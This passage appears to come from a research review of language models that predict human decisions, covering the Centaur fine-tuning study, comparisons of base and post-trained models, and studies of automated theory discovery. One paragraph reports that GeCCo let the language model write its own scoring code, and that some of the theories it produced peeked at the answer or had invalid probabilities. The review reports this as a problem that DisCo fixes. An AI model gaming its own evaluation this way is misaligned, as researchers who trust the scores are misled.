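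u(a) = θ₁(1 − a)o + θ₂ / (1 + exp(−θ₃(a − 0.5))) + θ₄(1 − |a − 0.5|^θ₅) · (ln(1 + o))^θ₆

The first term is the money the player keeps. The second increases with the offer, as does the chance of acceptance. The third rewards offers near an even split, especially when the total is large. The language model changed the economists' assumptions about what people want but kept their theory of errors, the logistic quantal response rule, which makes the probability of an offer proportional to exp(u(a)).

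On held-out records, the formula's log loss was 5.31, compared with 5.95 for the best of three theories written by economists, so it gave the actual offers about 1.9 times as much probability. AutoBM also predicted buyers' bids in auctions better than hand-made theories did. In rock-paper-scissors, its advantage in log loss was tiny (1.074, compared with 1.099 for random guessing), although the formula predicted the right move 44% of the time instead of 33%. Xie and colleagues set no limit on how complicated the formulas could become.

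A theory can also score well even when its code contains an error. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and only three of the five final theories for each task were valid. Some of the invalid theories used the choice they were supposed to predict. Others assigned probabilities that did not add up to one, which was possible because GeCCo lets the language model write the code that calculates its own score.

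Kwon and colleagues' own system, DisCo, prevents the model from accessing the scoring code, rejects theories that look ahead, and simplifies theories with redundant parameters. All 15 of its final theories were valid. When they switched off both the checks and the simplification in one planning task, the average BIC improved from 221 to 158. They attribute this largely to overfitting and broken rules, so choosing theories by score alone would have favored the worse ones.

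GeCCo and DisCo used different language models and different learning tasks, yet both produced theories in which people gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. This agreement is encouraging, although both language models may have been trained on the same psychology papers. All three systems' theories were tested on new people or new records from the same task, not on a new task.

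### How many choices does a prompt need?

Simple copying sets a useful benchmark. If 60% of people take a gamble and a forecaster predicts whatever share took it among n randomly chosen people, the expected squared error is

0.6 × 0.4 / n = 0.24 / n

With three people, copying has an error of 0.08, much worse than the 0.01 from always predicting 50%. Copying does better than that constant forecast only with more than 24 people. With 100 people the error is 0.0024, so the forecaster hardly needs a language model for this gamble. In-context examples are most useful when there are too few for copying to be accurate, or when they come from a different problem.

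The studies that systematically vary the number of examples come from other fields. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out an altered arithmetic rule from 0 to 512 examples. GPT-5 improved up to about 32 examples and then leveled off. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 barely improved, getting 17% right with no examples and 19% with either 8 or 64. Predicting human choices would probably require more examples, because people, unlike an arithmetic rule, don't always give the same answer to the same question.

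Adding examples to the prompt can also reduce performance. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on general tasks rose with the number of examples, then declined. Two Qwen2.5 models built for long prompts dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as training on 5,000 cases. As the data grew, however, training kept improving the model while longer prompts made it worse.

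It is unclear where that crossover lies for human choices, but it may come early. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on only 30 human observations made simulated answers substantially more varied and brought their distribution closer to the human one.

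## Do base models predict people better than post-trained ones?

In games with many rounds, base models predict people's choices better than their post-trained versions do. For a single decision with no history, which version predicts better depends on how the researcher elicits and scores the predictions. Switching to a base model is itself a way to correct predictions, and it requires access to that model but no behavioral data or theory.

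### Reading a prediction from the answer words

A base model often doesn't answer questions, so asking both kinds of model for a forecast would be an unfair comparison. Shapira and colleagues instead gave each model the rules of a game and everything that had happened up to a person's decision, then calculated its prediction from the probabilities it assigned to the answer words. If a model assigns 54% to "accept", 36% to "reject" and 10% to all other words, its prediction is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or a 60% chance that the person accepts. This method works for both kinds of model on the same input because neither has to write an answer.

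The method fails when a model gives the answer words little probability. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a type of game if either model gave those words less than 80% probability on average. They also dropped pairs in which neither model's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.3 with what people did.

### Ten thousand decisions in four kinds of game

The comparison covers 10,050 human decisions and 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, which come from 23 families and have up to 72 billion parameters. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products of varying quality to a buyer over 20 rounds. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with a different partner.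 The repeated matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The winner of each pair is the model whose predictions correlate more strongly with people's choices. The last two rows cover decisions with no history, namely matrix games played once and choices between two lotteries.

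| Task | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The filters widen base models' lead in the multi-round result. Without the filters, base models won 380 of 480 comparisons, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of nearly 10 to 1. The pairs also aren't independent, because many come from the same developer and a few share the same post-trained model. The paper's tiny p-values therefore overstate the certainty, but neither this nor the filtering changes the direction of the result.

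Win counts don't measure accuracy, and no model of either kind reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because each case is one person's yes-or-no decision. The gap between paired base and post-trained models was still sometimes large. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

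### Can a prompt close the gap?

In the main comparison, post-trained models received the chat format they were trained on, which puts markers around each speaker's turn, while base models received plain text. This difference doesn't explain the base models' advantage. They still won about 5 to 1 when both models received plain text, and by about the same ratio when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on.

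A more serious worry is that the standard prompt puts the model in the participant's role, so a post-trained model might play the game itself instead of predicting someone else's move. Shapira and colleagues tested this in bargaining and negotiation by telling the models to predict what a human participant had decided. Base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with this instruction and 101 to 5 under the standard prompt. Describing the participant as selfish, emotional, inexperienced or concerned with fairness also made little difference. Across ten usable prompt wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

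Four other wordings were unusable, which points to a practical drawback of base models. The probability these models gave to the answer words could fall from about 90% to below 10% when the prompt ended in ordinary prose instead of a half-finished line of structured data.

### Why history matters

The reversal between repeated and one-shot decisions also appears inside the games. The table gives base wins first and post-trained wins second.

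| Game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

Only the first-round result in bargaining is clearly more than chance. But in all three games the results shift a lot after the first round, while the rules, people and models stay the same.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the swing to differences in how people play one-shot and repeated games. In simple one-shot games, people stay fairly close to what theory prescribes, and their choices correlated 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The post-trained models' predictions were also closer to equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Over many rounds, people retaliate, reward good behavior and build reputations, so models that lean toward the equilibrium predict their choices less accurately than models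 that don't.

Another explanation is that post-training makes models worse at adjusting their predictions to the history. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested three model families on tasks in which earlier examples should change the prediction, such as guessing a person's next survey answer from the previous ones. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, with examples supplied in the same way, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Post-trained models can evidently still use examples that remind them how to do a task, but they are worse at revising their predictions when examples contradict them, which a forecaster has to do when a bargaining partner turns out to be stubborn.

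Both explanations fit the data, and both may be right. A researcher could test them separately by looking at later rounds in which people happened to follow the equilibrium. If post-trained models still predicted less accurately than base models in those rounds, their use of the history would be the more likely cause.

### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained models on a much wider range of behavior. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, from gambles and economic games to memory tests and judgments about whether a string of letters is a word. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. The score is the negative log-likelihood a model assigns to each of the person's responses, given the transcript up to that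 point.

Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted people better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every comparison, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images, all below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered a small effect.

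The loss has grown in newer models. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving over these generations, so the widening gap isn't due to worse base models.

Describing the participant barely improved predictions. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and post-trained models. It was negligible even in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behavior. The transcript may already contain most of the useful information in such a description, because a few dozen choices are better evidence about a person than their age.

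### Do the two studies conflict?

Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predict behavior in lotteries and one-shot games better than base models do. But Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice and economic games. Psych-201 includes data from the same one-shot game experiment.

Whether the model is given the person's earlier answers explains much of this. Shapira and colleagues presented lotteries by themselves, but in a Psych-201 transcript they follow the person's answers to earlier problems. Nearly every response in Psych-201 is therefore more like a later round than a first one. Scoring only the first response in each session would test this explanation directly.

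The result also depends on the measure, because negative log-likelihood penalizes overconfidence and correlation does not. In one test by Sorensen and colleagues, the models saw no earlier answers and had to match a whole distribution, mostly of human opinions and judgments. The base model came closer in 20 of 21 comparisons, so a lack of history doesn't by itself favor post-trained models. The post-trained models' 62 wins on lotteries show that they order gambles better, but not that they give better percentages.

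Prompt format can't explain the disagreement. Binz and colleagues used plain text because the chat format made post-trained models' predictions worse, yet post-trained models predicted people's behavior on the lotteries better than base models did, even in chat format.

### Approved behavior or overconfidence?

Post-training could harm predictions in two different ways. Suppose a base model predicts that 60% of people will retaliate against someone who cheated them and 40% will forgive.

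Post-training might only make the model more deterministic, giving more probability to the answer it already favored. For example, if the model gives retaliation 60% and the alternative 40%, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them raises retaliation to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

Or post-training might shift the model toward behavior that raters approve of, which is the explanation Shapira and colleagues prefer. In the standard theory of training on ratings, the new probability of an answer x is

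p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability, r the reward, and β a number that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If forgiveness earns a reward 1 point higher than retaliation and β is 0.5, its probability is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to retaliation. The prediction becomes 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.6), or 83% for forgiveness. Here the favorite has changed.

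Accuracy can distinguish these cases because it depends only on which option a model rates most likely. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate, which overconfidence alone would not cause. Some individual bargaining results are even harder to attribute to overconfidence, which is unlikely to reverse the direction of a correlation. The base version of Llama-3-70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions, while the post-trained version had one of −0.36. The post-trained version tended to give a higher chance of acceptance to the offers that people refused.

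This does not show that approval is the cause. Shapira and colleagues use "normative" both for what raters like and for what game theory prescribes. These conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, because raters presumably favor cooperation while the equilibrium is to defect. Predictions closer to equilibrium are therefore poor evidence of a bias toward niceness. In Psych-201, the largest losses were in reasoning and the psychology of language, where approval of kind or fair behavior matters little. Training toward correct answers could explain the losses in reasoning, since people often reason incorrectly.

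Models also become overconfident during post-training, even before they are trained on preferences. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to produce answers in stated proportions. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 attempts. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developer publishes every stage of training, the average distance from the target grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

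The most likely explanation is that post-training makes forecasts more extreme, moves some of them toward a different answer, and makes them less responsive to earlier choices. No study has yet measured how much each effect contributes in the multi-round games.

### Asking for a percentage instead

GPT-4o could describe the target distribution even though its answers did not follow it. When Jang and colleagues asked it to state the proportions in a single answer, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. On 100 real survey questions, its stated percentages differed from the human results by 0.22, compared with 0.46 for simulated respondents. A post-trained model's answer-word probabilities can therefore understate how much information it has about people.

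Post-trained models predict people better than base models in some comparisons. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, judgments and choices, with 0 for a uniform guess and 100 for a perfect match. It used the probabilities that base models assigned to the answer words, but asked post-trained models to state percentages. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after post-training. Small post-trained models still did badly, and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored −21.4, which is worse than a uniform guess.

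Post-training helped most when people agreed. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, the benefit was as high as 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, and it shrank steadily as answers became more divided. It reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means full agreement and 1 means an even split. With two options, that corresponds to about 76% of people choosing the same one. At higher entropy, base models did better.

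A large post-trained model that states a percentage is often the better forecaster for a single question with no history, unless people are closely divided. Stated percentages might also narrow the gap between base and post-trained models in multi-round games, but neither study tested this. SimBench contains no such games, and Shapira and colleagues used only the probabilities that models assigned to answer words.

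### Open models and artificial opponents

Both main studies cover only models with public parameters, because the leading companies don't release the base versions of their best models. Closed models do show one of the same symptoms, too little variety in their predictions. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the predictions of Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's responses did, although the average predictions were fairly accurate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the tasks asked for a prediction about one person at a time, and sensible best guesses about individuals always vary less than their actual responses.

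Both studies also read predictions from the probability of the next word, which captures an immediate answer, even from a reasoning model. Neither study therefore shows how well post-trained models would predict after reasoning through a person's record.

Finally, people played against language models in all four of Shapira and colleagues' games. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the counterpart had a name such as Alice, and nobody told participants what it was. In the matrix games, they knew it might be artificial. People may well have reacted naturally, but to a machine's offers and messages, which may be more polite and more uniform than a human's. Most of Psych-201 involves no such opponent, and base models' advantage there is much smaller.

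## How does fine-tuning on human decisions work, and what does it gain?

Fine-tuning on records of human choices typically raises the probability that a model assigns to people's actual choices by 15% to 20% in familiar kinds of experiments. In unfamiliar kinds, the gain is less certain and depends more on the model's size. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, so post-training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people. Developers usually train models to give helpful or correct answers, but this fine-tuning trains them to predict what people did, including their mistakes.

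### Turning an experiment into text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe a fine-tuning procedure that much later work follows. They created Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

They first rewrote each experiment as text by hand, staying close to the original instructions. Each document covers one participant's whole session, including what the person read, what they chose and what happened next. Double angle brackets mark the person's responses. *Centaur*, the preprint of the same study (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), includes part of a session from choices13k. The table shows this excerpt with a shortened opening and identifies which parts count toward the loss, the error that training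 reduces.

| Text | Counts toward the loss |
|---|---|
| Instructions for choosing between two gambles by pressing a key | No |
| L: 10 points (80%) or −25 points (20%). B: 0 points (20%) or 5 points (80%). | No |
| You press | No |
| **B** | Yes |
| You get 5 points. L would have paid 10. | No |
| You press | No |
| **B** | Yes |
| You get 5 points. L would have paid −25. | No |

The participant pressed B three more times. B has the higher expected value, 4 points against 3 for L. But two gambles later, the same person turned down a guaranteed 8 points five times for a 95% chance of 5 points and a 5% chance of 54, which is worth less on average. In the next gamble, they again chose the long shot all five times, over a guaranteed 20 points. A model that reads the session in order can pick up this preference for long shots.

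### Scoring only the responses

Ordinary training scores a language model on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur only on the human responses:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(cᵢ | all the text before cᵢ)

where c₁ to c_N are the N responses. This is the same log loss that researchers use to test forecasts. If the model gives probabilities of 60%, 75% and 90% to a person's first three presses, the loss is

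−(ln 0.60 + ln 0.75 + ln 0.90) / 3 ≈ 0.30

A model that gave 50% each time would have a loss of 0.69. The loss leaves out the instructions and outcomes, so that training teaches the model to predict choices rather than write instructions. They still affect the predictions because they come before each response in the model's input.

### Training a small set of added parameters

Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would take a great deal of computer memory. Binz and colleagues instead froze them and trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that correct the output of each layer. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a large table of parameters W. With an adapter, its output becomes

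Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂

The table L₁ condenses the input into r numbers, where r is called the rank, and L₂ expands those numbers into a correction. The constant α scales the correction. Training changes only L₁ and L₂.

If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million parameters. At rank 8, which was used for Centaur, L₁ and L₂ together have 131,072, or 0.2% as many. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training made only one pass through the data, because further passes led to overfitting, and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

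### The first version, in 2023

In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) left the language model itself, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, unchanged. They ran descriptions of experiments through it, recorded the activity of its final layer, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict human choices from that activity.

On choices13k, the fine-tuned model had a log loss half that of the original LLaMA and 3% below that of BEAST, a specialized theory of choice between gambles. Binz and Schulz also used the horizon task, in which people learn about two options by trying them. The fine-tuned model's log loss per choice on this task was 0.39, compared with 0.43 for a specialized learning model and 0.69 for the original LLaMA, which did about as well as a coin flip. Most of the fine-tuned model's lead over the specialized model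 disappeared when Binz and Schulz adjusted both to each participant, with both scoring about 0.36.

They also fitted one formula to both datasets and tested it on a third task, in which one option came with stated odds and the other with a list of past outcomes. The formula's log loss was 24% lower than a coin flip's, while the original LLaMA did worse than a coin flip. People in that experiment gave too much weight to the option with stated odds, and so did the fitted model, although it hadn't been trained on any of their choices.

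### How well Centaur predicts new people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialized models from psychology. Centaur therefore typically gave people's actual choices about 15% more probability than Llama did (e^0.14 ≈ 1.15).

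The next table, from the preprint, covers four experiments in which people chose between two options. A coin flip would score 0.693.

| Experiment | Specialized model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.427 |
| CPC18, another set of gambles | 0.661 | 0.412 | 0.339 |
| Smaller payment sooner or larger one later | 0.659 | 0.734 | 0.434 |
| Horizon task | 0.360 | 0.524 | 0.403 |

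For gambles, Llama and Centaur get more information than the specialized model, a version of prospect theory that uses only the payoffs and odds, with the same parameters for everyone. Their prompts also include the person's earlier choices, which can help prediction because participants often choose the same option several times in a row. Even Llama without fine-tuning beats prospect theory on both sets of gambles, so comparing Centaur with Llama is a better measure of what fine-tuning adds than comparing Centaur with prospect theory.

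Binz and colleagues tested how much the earlier choices matter by having Centaur predict each response separately in choices13k and the payment experiment. Without the earlier choices, Centaur only matched the specialized models. Centaur will therefore probably do much worse than its overall score suggests at forecasting choices in a new gamble when there is no record of the people involved.

Binz and colleagues count one exception to Centaur's lead over the specialized models, but the preprint's detailed results show two, the horizon task and a grammar test. Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, predicted participants' answers in the grammar test less well than a table of how often other participants gave each answer.

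Centaur can also simulate participants by making a series of choices, with its earlier choices included in the input for each new one. In the horizon task, its simulated players averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In another learning task, the simulated players varied in much the same way as people did, with some repeating choices that had just been rewarded and others planning ahead.

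Fine-tuning on other material didn't have the same effect. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, role-play or reason. None predicted human behavior better than the original Llama did.

### Using Centaur to improve a simple theory

Researchers can use Centaur's predictions to find where a simpler theory goes wrong. Binz and colleagues tried this on the task GeCCo also modeled, the one with four yes-or-no features. The features are positive or negative ratings from experts, some of whom are more reliable than others. Given the participants' choices, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that they pick the product with more positive ratings and, if tied, follow the most reliable expert.

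This rule predicted choices better than the theories in the original study but worse than Centaur. The cases in which only Centaur did well all had something in common. People had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with an average:

value = σ · (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) · (number of positive ratings)

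Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. The value of A is always 1, and the value of B is 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ), so A wins when σ is above about 0.62. Under the strict rule, B would always win.

The new formula fit the choices as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure similar to BIC on which lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule. In this case, the large model was most useful for helping to find a small theory that could then replace it.

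### New stories, rules and subjects

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments absent from its training data. The table gives the log loss in three of them.

| What was new | Specialized model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A third option in a task like the horizon task | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| The subject, logical reasoning | – | 1.92 | 1.65 |

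These gains over Llama are about as large as the gain on familiar experiments, or larger, but the experiments weren't equally new. The first changed only the story around a familiar task. Centaur had already trained on tasks similar to the second, with two options and with more than three. The specialized model did little better than a random guess in the second experiment, but Binz and colleagues had fitted it only to the two-option version.

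Centaur's training may have included a test similar to the logic questions, which came from law school admission tests and look like the hardest case. Psych-101 contains a grammar test from the same study, in which people guessed how many of 20 questions they would get right and then answered them. If the logic test had the same format, Centaur had already learned how people respond to such a test, though not to those questions.

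In a later test on more new tasks, Binz and colleagues (2026) ran Centaur on experiments from Psych-201 that were absent from Psych-101. On average, it predicted people better than the same model did before fine-tuning (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10), so the true average gain is probably between about 0.1 and 0.5. That is probably larger than the typical loss from ordinary post-training. Fine-tuning may still not help on a particular task, as Centaur's poor result in the 11–20 game shows.

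### Does the model have to be large?

A small model is enough for familiar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated Centaur's training with fourteen base models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters, using the same data and scoring only the responses. Their main comparisons cover eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

Fine-tuning lowered these eight models' log loss on new participants by an average of 0.188 nats (the unit for log loss calculated with natural logarithms), so the models gave people's actual choices about 21% more probability. Model size mattered far less, since after fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's log loss was only 0.019 nats lower than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's, a difference of about 2% in probability.

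A larger adapter could make up for a smaller model. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.513 with an adapter of rank 64, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model's 0.516 at rank 4. At rank 32, the smallest Qwen model already matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524 at rank 8.

Model size mattered much more in 18 new experiments from Psych-201. The table shows how much log loss fell with a tenfold increase in model size, before and after fine-tuning.

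| Family | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated large models' advantage over small ones in familiar experiments, but large models kept most of their advantage in new experiments. A plausible reason is that small models can learn from the data how people behave in the 160 experiments, but can't get from it the broader knowledge that helps large models understand a new experiment.

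Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted behavior in the new experiments better than Qwen3-14B, the best model without fine-tuning, which scored 0.869. All fourteen beat it in familiar experiments. Most of the fine-tuned models were much smaller than Qwen3-14B, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning made them worse. It is also compatible with Centaur's gain on Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues measured against Centaur's own starting model. But this is the comparison that matters to a forecaster, because a large base model without behavioral training can be a better choice for a new task than a small model trained on millions of human decisions.

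Adding more participants to the same experiments would probably help little. Oh and Gobet doubled the training data four times, from a sixteenth of Psych-101 to all of it, and their largest model gained 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and finally 0.008 nats. Every subset contained all 160 experiments, so these gains came from adding participants. They did not vary the number of experiments, but they expect greater variety to help more because the models still differed widely on unfamiliar tasks.

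Findings on the side effects of fine-tuning differ somewhat. Centaur did about as well as Llama on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Oh and Gobet report that their models lost some ability in areas far from the training data.

### Rewarding reasoning that ends in a good forecast

Centaur answers at once and doesn't explain its predictions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, instead let a model reason in words and rewarded it when the reasoning led to an accurate forecast. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 90% of the problems in choices13k and tested it on the other 10%. The model had to predict the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and its main reward was

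reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

The reward was zero if the two predicted shares didn't add up to 100%. The model earned a small bonus for reasoning first and giving its forecast in the required format. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In a simplified case, three answers predict that 95%, 75% and 60% of people will choose gamble B. If 71% choose it, the rewards are 0.76, 0.96 and 0.89. The average reward is 0.87, so training strongly favors the reasoning behind the 75% prediction, slightly favors that behind 60% and discourages that behind 95%, without anyone having to judge whether the reasoning is good psychology.

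Zhu and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, one that scored all the text and one that scored only the human percentages, as in Centaur's training. The last two rows of the table give results published with the dataset in 2021, for neural networks that received the odds and payoffs as numbers.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all text | 0.0144 |
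| Fine-tuning on human percentages only | 0.0155 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 0.0148 |
| Neural network that mixes several theories | 0.0113 |
| Neural network based on prospect theory | 0.0204 |

The three language models did not differ significantly. Each typically missed the human percentage by about 12 points, a large improvement on uncorrected models. In Liu and colleagues' tests on most of the same collection, the percentages GPT-4o gave after reasoning had an error of 0.128, while a constant forecast of 50% would have had an error of about 0.05. The best specialized network was still more accurate than the fine-tuned language models, and all of these tests used new gambles rather than a new kind of task.

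In its reasoning, the trained model usually compared the expected values of the two gambles, factored in people's attitudes to risk and then gave a percentage. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the ideas in this reasoning. Expected value and risk aversion each accounted for roughly 29% to 36% of them. The reasoning also included loss aversion, a preference for certain outcomes and, sometimes, the idea that some people seek risk.

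GPT-4o's overconfident forecasts also started from expected values, so the calculation itself is evidently not the cause of the overconfidence. A model trained on the percentages of people who chose each option can start from the same calculation and learn how many people will choose the option it favors.

To check whether the reasoning depended on the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human percentages with the choices of an imaginary person who always maximizes expected value. The model's reasoning was soon mostly about expected value, although risk aversion still came up occasionally, perhaps because the prompt referred to human choices. They also swapped reasoning between the original and trained models and concluded that the better reasoning contributed to the better forecasts.

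Zhu and colleagues suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to rational explanations of risky choice, since the model relied on expected value so often. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the original Qwen model already compared expected values before any training. Its reliance on them may reflect how language models work more than how people choose. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that this training can produce new theories, because it mainly draws out ideas the model already contains. They suggest that a model that predated prospect theory would probably not have discovered the theory this way.

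Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model and more computing power. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, it produced significantly worse forecasts than either kind of ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma failed to calculate and compare expected values in its reasoning. When Gemma was fine-tuned to answer directly, it predicted people's decisions about as well as Qwen did. Reinforcement learning is therefore worth using mainly when a researcher wants to read the reasoning as well as use the forecast.

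### Socrates and Be.FM

Two other projects trained on different kinds of records. The table shows how much their data tell a model about each person.

| Training data | People | Responses | Responses per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101, for Centaur | 60,092 | 10.7 million | 178 |
| SocSci210, for Socrates | 400,491 | 2.9 million | 7 |
| Economic games, for Be.FM | 68,790 | 82,057 | 1.2 |

Socrates, the model family introduced in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, predicts people's answers in survey experiments. In a typical experiment, people read different versions of a news story and then rate how worried they are about the economy. The model receives a person's age, income and other details, the version they read and the question, but none of their earlier answers. In studies outside the training data, the larger Socrates model's predicted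 distributions were 26% closer to people's than those of its starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. The distance between two distributions is how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one into the other. It is around 0.2 for a uniform guess and around 0.1 at best, so even a perfect model could reduce it only by about half.

Socrates improved by 71% when its training data included other versions of the same experiment. If the same limits apply to this result, the starting model must have been considerably worse than a uniform guess, which makes the gain less impressive. The result still suggests that a researcher who has tested a few versions of a message on people could use a fine-tuned model to choose which others to test. Training on 10% of an experiment's data also lowered the error for its remaining participants by 13%. But many of these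 outcomes are opinions and stated intentions, so the gains may not carry over to choices with money at stake.

Be.FM, a model by Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), is closer to the games discussed so far. Its training data combine records of six economic games with 17,667 people's answers to a 50-question personality test and the abstracts of 2,703 behavioral science papers. The games provide barely more than one record per player, so a model can learn from them how people's choices are spread but very little about how one person's choices are related. Huang and colleagues describe four uses for Be.FM: predicting behavior, inferring a person's characteristics, suggesting how circumstances affect choices, and applying research findings to practical problems. These uses need different measures of success, so no single figure for Be.FM's gain is comparable with Centaur's. Be.FM is built on Llama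 3.1, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers access only on request, which makes independent comparisons harder than with Centaur.

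## What changes when a model is trained on human play in games?

Fine-tuning on human play has improved models' predictions of people and brought their own choices closer to people's. Some of the improvement in prediction may come from lower confidence, because a model that becomes less sure of every answer can score better without learning anything about how people play. To tell whether a model has learned how people play, researchers need a wide variety of games, many human choices in each, and a good theory of play for comparison.

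### People's choices in 2,416 small games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) provide all three in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 1,208 games by computer, each with two players, two options per player and payoffs of 1 to 50 points. Counting each player's side separately gives 2,416 decision problems. They left out games in which every equilibrium requires players to randomize.

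The data contain 93,460 decisions by 4,673 Americans, or about 39 per problem. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback, and one randomly chosen game paid a cent per point. The data therefore show how people play a game the first time they see it. Shapira and colleagues used the same problems for their one-shot matrix games, where post-trained models usually predicted people better than base models did.

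The table shows one of the games, with the player's own points first and the other player's second.

| Choice | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

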